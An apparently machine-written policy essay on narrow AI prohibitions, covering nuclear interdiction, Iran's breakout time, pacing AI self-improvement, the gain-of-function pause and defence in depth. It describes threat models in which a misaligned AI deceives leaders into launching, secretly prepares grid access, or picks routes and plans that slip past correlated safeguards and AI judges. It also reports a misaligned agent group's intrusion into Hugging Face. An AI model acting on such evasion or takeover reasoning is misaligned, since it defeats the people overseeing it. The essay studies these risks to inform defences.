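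Another option is to forbid a step that several fast routes share. In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009) looked for such steps in a model of a country secretly building its first nuclear weapons. The project has about 200 tasks and a choice of three technologies for enriching uranium. Outsiders try to delay it with mild measures such as trade embargoes, and the country sees these measures before it chooses a technology and decides which tasks to speed up. If the outsiders obstruct only one technology, the country can switch to another. But all three require cascade loading, the feeding of uranium gas into a chain of connected enrichment stages, and this step remained a weak point however much effort the outsiders made. The case study uses fictitious costs, so it demonstrates a method and doesn't forecast what any real country would do.

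In the blackout example, the shared step might be breaking into industrial control software. A ban on that would cover the grid, the pipelines, and probably many targets nobody had listed.

Defenders can also shorten their response time. If they cut it from 30 days to 10, they can respond to the 12-day attack in time without having to predict its target. They can keep some resources in reserve as well. Brown and colleagues point out that outsiders who do this and plan again as the project proceeds can do no worse than those who commit everything at the start. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* models both a plan fixed beforehand and one that adapts. A treaty that governments can amend only at a summit is much closer to the fixed plan.

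### Minutes to decide

A land-based nuclear missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes less. A leader who wants to fire before the missile lands has only part of that time to decide, because officers first have to detect the missile, check that it is real and brief the leader, and any order then has to reach the launch crews.

An AI cyberattack on a nuclear command network would put leaders under similar pressure, and automation can use up the few minutes they have. In an example from The Straits Times, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened.

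Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental or still under investigation. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing US–China crisis line is much use. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days.

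A rule that humans must decide on nuclear use could stop some false alarms from starting a war, but it would not give the leader more time to decide. It would also still let AI write the summary that the leader reads. Perry World House argues that the military consequences of AI depend more on organisations than on what any single model can do. If a command staff is used to trusting the AI's summary, a leader with only a few minutes would find it hard to question.

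False warnings are also a close substitute for the nuclear command route, as pipelines were for the grid. A misaligned system that can deceive a president into launching doesn't need launch authority itself, and deception may be just as quick. The 2024 statement on human control therefore adds little warning time against such a system. To slow this route, governments would need a rule that gives the person deciding more time, such as a promise not to launch on a warning alone.

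### Iran and breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers is the most complete real-world attempt to lengthen the fastest route to a weapon without settling what the other side intends. Iran said its nuclear programme was peaceful, and the United States suspected otherwise. The agreement left that dispute open and limited Iran's equipment and materials.

Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* lists the deal's main limits. Iran had to cut its centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,104 for ten years and enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, whereas weapons typically need about 90 per cent. It also had to redesign a reactor that could have made plutonium for a bomb. In The Iran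 Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015), a briefing transcript, a US official adds that Iran's stock of enriched uranium would fall from roughly 10,000 kilograms to 300. Iran also agreed not to pursue certain activities needed to build a bomb, such as making uranium metal parts.

American officials defended the agreement by pointing to its effect on "breakout time", which the White House defined as the time Iran would need to acquire enough material for one weapon if it broke its commitments. President Obama had told his negotiators to secure a breakout time of at least one year, lasting for ten years. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on Obama's National Security Council, later wrote that the year was meant to allow time "to generate an international response", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

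| Date | Situation | Official estimate of breakout time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Before the limits took effect | 2 to 3 months |
| January 2016 | Limits in force | 12 months or more |
| March 2022 | The US had withdrawn and Iran had exceeded the limits | As little as 1 week |
| May 2025 | Just before Israel and the US bombed Iran's enrichment plants | "Probably less than one week" |

The starting breakout time was disputed. The Heritage Foundation's *Is the Obama Administration Misleading Americans* complained that the administration had put it at over a year as recently as October 2013.

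Donald Trump ended American participation in May 2018, and from July 2019 international inspectors verified that Iran was exceeding the limits. Iran did so openly, rather than by finding an unlisted route. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials later thought that even a full return to the agreement would leave breakout time at less than a year, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges.

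### What the year did not measure

Breakout time covers only making the material for a bomb. When the negotiations ended, US intelligence thought Iran would also need about a year for the rest of the work on a weapon, which it could do while it enriched uranium. On these figures, Iran was about a year from a finished weapon both before and after the agreement, because the other work would have taken about a year either way. The agreement lengthened enrichment, which was the part inspectors were best placed to see. If Iran had secretly completed the other work first, only enrichment would have remained, and the agreement would have given the world a year to respond instead of two or three months.

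The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. The US government thought Iran was more likely to build a secret one, so the best-known argument for the agreement was about the less likely route. Officials responded that inspectors would follow uranium from the ore onwards, watch the manufacture of centrifuges and be able to visit suspicious sites, so Iran would have to hide a whole supply chain as well as a building. Neither the United States nor the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment. That is somewhat reassuring, though a well-hidden plant wouldn't have left any evidence either.

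Critics also objected that the limits would expire. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that even if Iran obeyed every rule, breakout time would fall to about 10 weeks in the thirteenth year and less than three weeks by the sixteenth. Officials at the 2015 briefing replied that future presidents would have all the same options, plus the knowledge gained from years of inspections.

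### Iran since the bombing

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, from FDD, a Washington think tank critical of the agreement, claims that the strikes set the programme back more than diplomacy ever did, at least temporarily. The strikes stopped enrichment, and US and Iranian officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed it. But the strikes had a more modest effect on how long Iran would need to build a finished weapon. According to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), sources told Reuters that US intelligence had estimated this time at three to six months before the June strikes and about nine to twelve months afterwards, and that the 2026 war had not changed the estimate.

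The strikes also left inspectors unable to see what Iran was doing. They had been visiting its nuclear facilities almost daily. Breakout time was under a week, so if they had visited monthly, Iran could have completed a breakout between two visits. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran may now need longer to build a bomb, but other countries could learn of an attempt much later.

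No new limits have replaced the old ones. In a June 2026 memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. That is a promise about its intentions, which the 2015 agreement had avoided relying on. By mid-November Iran was refusing to resume full inspections, the United States was threatening further attacks, and the two countries were still exchanging fire. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was asking for "gradual, technical steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

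### Noticing a slow attack

A slow route gives useful warning only if defenders can see its early steps. In the invented case, the three open routes take at least 120 days from the first step, but defenders can't respond until they notice something. Suppose the first signs appear as follows.

| Open route | Total time | First visible sign | Time left to respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pathogen | 120 days | Day 60 | 60 days |
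| Unnoticed build-up of money and computing power | 300 days | Day 290 | 10 days |
| Lawful political and economic influence | 1,500 days | None | None |

Only the pathogen now leaves the defenders their 30 days. The slowest route gives no warning, because each step looks like ordinary good service. Closing the two fast routes helps most if a system then turns to something like the pathogen, which requires laboratory work and supplies that somebody might notice.

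Slow routes may also become faster. Brown and colleagues let their imaginary country spend extra resources to finish tasks sooner, within limits. An AI system that could run thousands of copies of itself might do the same. If it cut the pathogen route from 120 days to 25, defenders who needed 30 days would be too late even if they noticed the first step.

### Who responds, and how soon

Noticing an attack helps only if somebody is able and willing to stop it. The White House had promised that sanctions would "snap back" if Iran broke the agreement. Inspectors verified the first breaches in July 2019, but the United Nations did not reimpose its sanctions until more than six years later, in September 2025, after the bombing, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The United States had left the agreement before Iran exceeded the limits, which made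 a united response harder, and governments also had diplomatic reasons to wait. Still, the episode suggests that 30 days is optimistic for any response that needs several governments to agree.

The people who have to act against an AI system could respond even more slowly if they depend on it. If the system is quietly gaining influence, a company whose profits come from it has a strong reason to accept an innocent explanation. A minister who relies on the system's advice might also rely on it to judge whether there is a problem.

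### Preparing in secret

A system might also do the slow preparation in secret and commit the forbidden act only at the end. Suppose it spends 300 days gaining access to the computers that control a power grid, without switching anything off. During that time it complies with a ban on attacking the grid. If nobody detects the preparation, defenders have only a few minutes between the attack and the harm, even though the route took 300 days from the decision to do harm.

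The Iran agreement dealt with this danger better than a ban only on making weapons-grade uranium would have. Such a ban would have let Iran keep nearly 20,000 centrifuges and a large stockpile ready in case it changed its mind. The agreement limited both, so Iran could not use its declared plants to stay within a few weeks of a bomb without first breaking the rules.

The AI prohibitions that governments have discussed mostly forbid the final act, such as launching a missile or starting a major military operation. To give warning time against a system that prepares in secret, they would also have to restrict the access and resources it may hold beforehand. For example, a rule could forbid AI systems from keeping access to another country's power grid controls, or from controlling more than a set amount of computing power without human approval. Inspectors could then look for breaches while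 there was still time to act.

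## Buying time

Even with plenty of warning, people may not know how to stop a dangerous AI system or correct its aims. Researchers might learn how if they had another year or two before anyone built such a system. Some narrow prohibitions could give them that time, even if they left every route to catastrophe open.

The delay a rule causes depends on when the danger would have arrived without it. The closest term to "buying time" in the current American debate is "pacing the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. The jurisdiction matters because a rule can delay these AIs in one country without delaying them elsewhere.

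### Which bans postpone anything

A ban on letting AI make launch decisions delays very little, because developers who obey it can still train the same models on the same dates. The same is true of bans on using AI to attack power grids.

A ban on an act that speeds up AI development could delay many later advances. The main candidate for such a ban is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. According to *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, better software has driven roughly half of AI progress in the last five years, and more computing power the rest. Once AI could do all the research, software might improve, say, ten times as fast. Diminishing returns, costly experiments and the need to retrain each model from scratch might prevent this, though the presentation treats none as decisive.

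The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Suppose that people working without AI would take three years to build a dangerous system, and that AI could take over the research today.

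| Who does the research | Pace of progress | Time until the danger arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI help | 1 | 3 years |
| People with AI help | 2 | 1.5 years |
| AI alone, with software improving ten times as fast | 5.5 | 6.5 months |

The last pace is 5.5 because half of progress speeds up tenfold and the other half doesn't change. A ban on fully automated research would keep developers at a pace of 2 and postpone the danger by about eleven months. A ban on all AI help would postpone it by almost two and a half years, but it would also outlaw the way AI companies now work. If full automation were no faster than people with AI help, banning it would cause no delay.

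The narrower ban would cause little delay if companies used the loophole the LessWrong commenter noticed and had humans approve the work as a formality. To prevent this, the rule would have to require human involvement substantial enough to take time.

A narrow prohibition could also be worth having if it keeps people checking how AI is developed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control, because securing and monitoring AI systems matters much more if they build their own successors. A person who has to understand each step might notice a problem, even if the checking delays development by only a few weeks.

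### Waiting periods and outright bans

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He had changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the intrusion into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computers.

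On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its five principles include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Developers might, for example, have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says it may lengthen. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

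Such a wait delays developers by less than its full length, because they can keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the last. In a 90-day wait, researchers using the old model do as much as they would have done in 75 days with the new one, so they lose 15 days. Over five generations of models, the delay comes to about two and a half months, or about 12 days under Anthropic's 14-day rule. But if a new model made research ten times faster, a 90-day wait would set them back 81 days. The rule would therefore slow gradual progress far less than a sudden acceleration, which is what Amodei most wants to prevent. It would cause a year or two of delay only if progress became very fast.

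Common Dreams (2026) reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". He thinks they would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would support a strong bill, because the only bill its lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

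Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, have proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke or evaded these provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls.

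The bill mostly caps capability, but it also includes narrow prohibitions. Casar said it would immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Ro Khanna, another House Democrat, said in a video quoted in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) that he also wants to ban self-improving AI.

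How much the Sanders–Casar bill would postpone depends partly on its definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' one-page summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, while their press release describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Some existing models might already meet the summary's definition, in which case the ban would amount to recalling them.

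The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress can't rush AI legislation. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

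### What a delay is worth

Suppose a dangerous kind of AI system would cause a catastrophe with probability *p* if it arrived on its original date, and safety work lowers that probability at a rate *r* a year. After a delay of *T* years the probability is

*p*·*e*^(−*rT*).

The formula assumes that each year of work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, about 9.5 per cent a year when *r* is 0.1. If *p* is 10 per cent, *r* is 0.1 and *T* is 1.5, the risk falls by about 14 per cent, to 8.6 per cent. The table keeps *p* at 10 per cent and varies *r* and *T*.

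| Rate of safety progress (*r*) | 6 weeks' delay | 18 months' delay | 5 years' delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.4% | 4.7% | 0.8% |

If *r* is zero, any delay is worthless. Nobody has measured *r*, and people who disagree about pausing often disagree about its value without saying so. If Amodei's "greatly reduce" means halving the risk in 18 months, he is assuming an *r* of about 0.46.

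Waiting also carries risks, such as a war breaking out in the meantime or a pandemic that advanced AI could have helped prevent. In the example, an 18-month delay removes 1.4 percentage points of risk, so it reduces overall risk only if waiting adds less than about 0.93 percentage points of other risk per year.

The best length of delay also depends on how fast safety work removes risk compared with how fast waiting adds it. Safety work removes one point of risk a year at first, then less as the remaining risk shrinks. If waiting adds half a point a year, the two rates become equal after about seven years, and any further delay adds more risk than it removes. If waiting adds 0.9 points a year, they become equal after about one year.

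### Whether the time gets used

The rate *r* depends on what people do with the delay and on when it comes. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then could not act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If he is right, a year of delay is worth more now than it was in 2023.

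The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would use the time for alignment, interpretability, more testing and what he calls "operational excellence". In a small example of such a delay, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company used the delay to move staff into security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is evidence that a company can find useful work to do in six weeks. But fixing security issues mainly protects models against theft and misuse, and the number fixed doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be.

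Outsiders can't easily check even the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. The post concedes that Anthropic probably moved something, because the company had told investors about the delay in an October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's 14-day rule also forbids capability research but exempts safety research, and the company decides which work belongs in each category.

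That exemption is hard to do without. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses the problem in a later essay on what he calls capability restraint. He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are too few and too slow. A rule that stopped AI from doing any AI research would postpone the danger but might also lower *r*. Suppose AI help raises *r* from 0.1 to 0.4. Then 18 months with an exemption for safety work would reduce the risk from 10 per cent to about 5.5 per cent, while 18 months without it would reduce the risk only to about 8.6 per cent. The exemption also gives developers a loophole, since methods for making a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

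### Developers who don't stop

A prohibition delays a system only until someone it doesn't cover builds the same one. A developer that is ahead can slow down to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but he notes that this gains only as much time as the lead allows. In October, Amodei said that Anthropic had been several months ahead earlier in the year and had probably given up a significant part of that lead by holding back one model from February to June.

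Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit how much time a pause can buy. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models depend heavily on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found gaps of 5 to 22 months on different benchmarks in November 2024. In October 2025 it used an index combining many benchmarks and put the average gap at about three months. If the leaders stopped for 18 months while everyone else continued at the same speed, a three-month gap would mean a three-month delay. With *r* at 0.1, the risk would fall only from 10 per cent to 9.75 per cent. If the developers who overtook the leaders were also less careful, so that *p* was 12 per cent for their systems, the pause would raise the risk.

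This probably overestimates how fast the followers would move. Some of them learn from the leaders, for instance by training on the outputs of stronger models, and would slow down without stronger models to copy. Frontier AI also needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith regards as a significant source of leverage. Amodei wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China for the same reason. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei says. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, because it is unclear how much of Amodei's opposition to such a pause comes from fear of China.

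Whether a rival would go along depends on its incentives. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, the more common comparison. In a stag hunt, each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50 per cent chance of human extinction and otherwise leads the world. If its rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent and the rival otherwise leads. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 per cent, and the country values the world that follows less than leading but more than its rival leading.

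If a world the country leads is worth 1, a world its rival leads is worth *v*, and extinction is worth 0, then rushing while the rival waits is worth 0.5. If both wait, and the resulting world is worth the average of 1 and *v*, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, which is more than 0.5 whenever *v* is more than about 0.11. So a country that trusts its rival to wait should wait too, unless it thinks a world the rival leads is worth less than about a ninth of one it leads. If it expects the rival to rush, it should rush too.

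Carlsmith warns that this works only if both sides believe in the danger. A government that doesn't may rush ahead regardless of what its rival does, and may not want an agreement. Trump's remarks suggest that the United States currently has such a government. A rule against unsupervised AI research is also much harder for a rival to check than a rule against moving missiles, because the forbidden work happens inside a company's data centres.

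### When the rule ends

While a pause lasts, companies can still buy chips and researchers can still develop ideas, so progress may be unusually fast once the rule ends, which would undo part of the delay. Carlsmith lists this build-up of chips and ideas, known as an overhang, among the ways restraint could do more harm than good.

Suppose a danger is two years away and a pause stops progress for 18 months. If progress then resumes at twice its old speed, the danger arrives a year after the pause ends. That is two and a half years from the start, so the 18-month pause delays the danger by only six months. People would also have one year instead of two to learn from the systems that come just before the dangerous one. A speed limit should cause a smaller jump than a full stop, since developers keep building and testing models. Governments could also lift a pause in stages.

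### Benefits that arrive late

The formula includes risk but not what people lose by waiting for good AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The benefit of this delay depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. If it would kill everyone, lowering its probability by 1.4 percentage points saves about 114 million lives on average. Roughly 90 million people die from all causes in 18 months, so the delay would save more lives on average than it lost even if earlier AI could have prevented all of those deaths. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the same delay saves about 140,000 lives on average, which is fewer than would be lost if earlier AI could have prevented even 100,000 deaths a year. Neither calculation includes future generations.

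A narrow ban sacrifices fewer of these benefits than a general pause. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models under a rule that limited only the automation of AI research.

### The pause on virus experiments

The US government has completed one narrow pause that allows a comparison. It concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011, two laboratories, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, including a possible exposure of staff to live anthrax, increased concern about such work.

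On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause such work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects at first, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them, including work on MERS. The pause did not cover other viruses, privately funded experiments or work that other governments paid for.

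Officials used the pause mainly to decide on rules. A federal advisory board led the review, a consultancy wrote a risk-benefit analysis of more than 1,000 pages, and the National Academies held two public meetings. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review procedure for that part on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The process took 38 months, longer than the year or two Amodei hopes for, and concerned a couple of dozen research projects.

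The department then approved flu experiments at the two laboratories whose ferret studies had started the dispute. The public learned of this from journalists in early 2019. Only three projects went through the new review in roughly its first five years. That could mean few scientists proposed dangerous experiments, or that the definition left too many of them out of the review.

One decision during the pause shows how much depended on the definition. In 2016 NIH judged that a project it was funding, which combined parts of different bat coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan, fell outside the pause. It told Congress in 2021 that mice infected with one of the combined viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original. (NIH also said that the viruses in the project were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.)

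The pause delayed some experiments and produced a new review procedure, but it did not settle how to define the research that needed review. In May 2025 Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy.

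## One layer of defence among several

Governments that sign a narrow prohibition can keep their other safeguards, so the prohibition doesn't have to prevent a catastrophe by itself, though critics often judge it as if it did. Engineers in dangerous industries don't expect any single safeguard to be enough. They use several, so that harm requires all of them to fail, an approach called defence in depth. A prohibition that leaves some routes open may be worth having if other safeguards cover those routes.

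### Reactors and Swiss cheese

In a typical nuclear power plant, sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a concrete building surrounds the vessel. Radioactive material escapes only if it gets through all three. Emergency cooling makes an escape less likely, and evacuation plans limit the harm if one occurs.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the numerical side of this approach to the nuclear and aerospace industries, especially the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts broke a reactor catastrophe into smaller failures, estimated a probability for each, and combined the probabilities according to which failures had to happen together.

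The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents is the best-known image of layered defence. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and the holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

AI companies and scientists now also speak of defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, describes it as layers of independent safeguards and compares it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections substantially although none is fully effective alone. It lists red lines as one way to reduce risk, but notes that they are hard to agree on and enforce. The protection these layers give depends mainly on whether they are independent.

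### How much three layers are worth

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people recommend layers of defence without saying how much protection each one adds. The simplest calculation, which assumes that safeguards fail independently, is very encouraging. If three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

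This calculation fails when one event or weakness defeats several safeguards together, which is called a common-cause failure. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had backup generators in case it lost outside power. In 2011 an earthquake cut off that power, and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all the generators.

Engineers often allow for such events with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats every safeguard at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *q*, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

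β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)^*n*.

With *q* and β both at 0.1, the shared cause disables all three safeguards 1 per cent of the time. Each safeguard also fails independently 9 per cent of the time, and three such failures coincide about 0.07 per cent of the time. In total, all three fail together about 1.07 per cent of the time, more than ten times as often as fully independent safeguards would.

| Number of safeguards | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
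| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.00% |

With β at 0.1, the risk never falls below 1 per cent, however many safeguards engineers add. A fourth safeguard lowers it from 1.07 to 1.01 per cent. Halving β and keeping three safeguards would lower it to 0.59 per cent.

### Judges with the same blind spots

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much the failures of real AI safeguards overlap. The safeguards inspect an AI agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. One is a set of 174 rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of the action, and the others are AI models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block.

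The rules missed 13.4 per cent of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5 per cent. Together they missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent. But two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent together missed 5.2 per cent, nearly five times the 1.1 per cent expected. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a β of about 0.46. Judges from different companies also tended to miss the same actions. This is partly because some dangerous actions are hard for any judge to recognise, but Yang could not establish how much of the overlap this explains.

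Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the chance that all the layers miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges are worth about 1.3 independent layers. By the same measure, the three safeguards with β at 0.1 are worth slightly less than two.

The test also included a cruder list of 50 forbidden patterns, its closest equivalent to a narrow prohibition. The list missed 86 per cent of the dangerous actions. Yet when Yang added it to each of the four possible groups of three judges, it caught two or three actions that all three judges had let through. Here, an action that a judge sent to a human for review counts as let through. If review counts as a catch, the list helped only one of the four groups.

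So a poor safeguard can add something to good ones if it fails in different places, though here it added very little. Conversely, an extra pack of rules reduced the main rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the groups of three judges had let through. To find out what a narrow rule is worth, a government would have to look at what its other safeguards miss as well as at the rule's own record.

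### Routes where the rule is not a layer

In the Swiss cheese model, each layer of defence has small, scattered holes. A narrow prohibition has one very large hole, and anyone can tell from the text what it leaves uncovered. In the case with five routes, the agreement provides a layer of defence for nuclear command and power grids but none on the other three routes.

Suppose the two powers also have two independent safeguards that cover every route, each failing 10 per cent of the time. Without the agreement, 1 per cent of the original risk gets past both. If the agreement also fails 10 per cent of the time on the routes it covers, which carry 40 per cent of the original risk, then 0.1 per cent of the risk on those routes gets through, compared with 1 per cent on the open ones. Overall, 0.64 per cent gets through, so the agreement removes 36 per cent of the risk that the other safeguards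 left.

That benefit assumes that nothing moves to the open routes, which is true of accidents. A misaligned system that can choose its route will take one with two safeguards over one with three, and it will still succeed 1 per cent of the time. Governments could remove the advantage of switching by adding a third safeguard to each of the three open routes.

Some of these extra safeguards don't have to involve AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier that refuses a suspicious order can stop a terrorist from making an engineered pathogen, even if an AI system has already given the terrorist all the advice they need.

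The agenda organises its safety research as defence in depth. Its 2025 edition had three parts: risk assessment, safer development, and control after release. Recent incidents showed that prevention alone is not enough, so the 2026 edition adds societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse.

The route of lawful political and economic influence is harder to cover with a layer of defence. The *International AI Safety Report* says that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks, which arise from the wide use of AI across society.

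### An opponent who looks for the gap

Multiplying the probabilities that each defence fails makes sense for random faults, such as a valve and an alarm breaking independently, but not for an intelligent opponent, who searches for a moment when both are broken.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans for causing a catastrophe, and each of three independent safeguards misses 100 of them. On average, one plan gets past all three. If an accident is like a plan picked at random, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through. An opponent who knows some of what the safeguards miss can choose a plan with a much higher chance.

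| Safeguards whose gaps the opponent knows | Plans it still has to choose from | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One | 100 | 1% |
| Two | 10 | 10% |
| All three | 1 | 100% |

The safeguards are the same in every row. Their failures are independent throughout, so a study of random errors would not detect the difference.

A reader of *plans to build agi with nuclear reactor like safety lack*, a LessWrong forum article about companies' use of defence in depth, objected that correlations between failures don't matter when an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen together. Its author accepted the criticism, but it goes too far if the adversary's knowledge is incomplete. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) raises the same worry about a very powerful AI system and answers that such a system would not know exactly which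 defences people had put in place.

A treaty weakens that answer because its text is public, so a system can learn exactly which acts are forbidden. In the example, that knowledge alone makes the opponent ten times as likely to succeed as one that knows nothing. Governments could still keep their detection methods secret, but rivals who want to reassure each other have to reveal something about how they check.

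The opponent's chances also depend on whether it can practise. A system with a private copy of the safeguards could try all 1,000 plans and keep the one that works. Without a copy, it would have to try them in the real world, where its first failure might expose it. Yang's figures come from a test without such an opponent, and Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rule set missed 52.9 per cent of dangerous actions from a technical field it was not designed for.

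### Do alignment methods fail together?

Treaties are one layer, and the training that is supposed to make AI systems safe is another. Companies use several training methods, partly in the hope that each will make up for the others' weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether this hope is reasonable. They took seven methods from the research literature:

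- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that it will outgrow the supervisor's mistakes.
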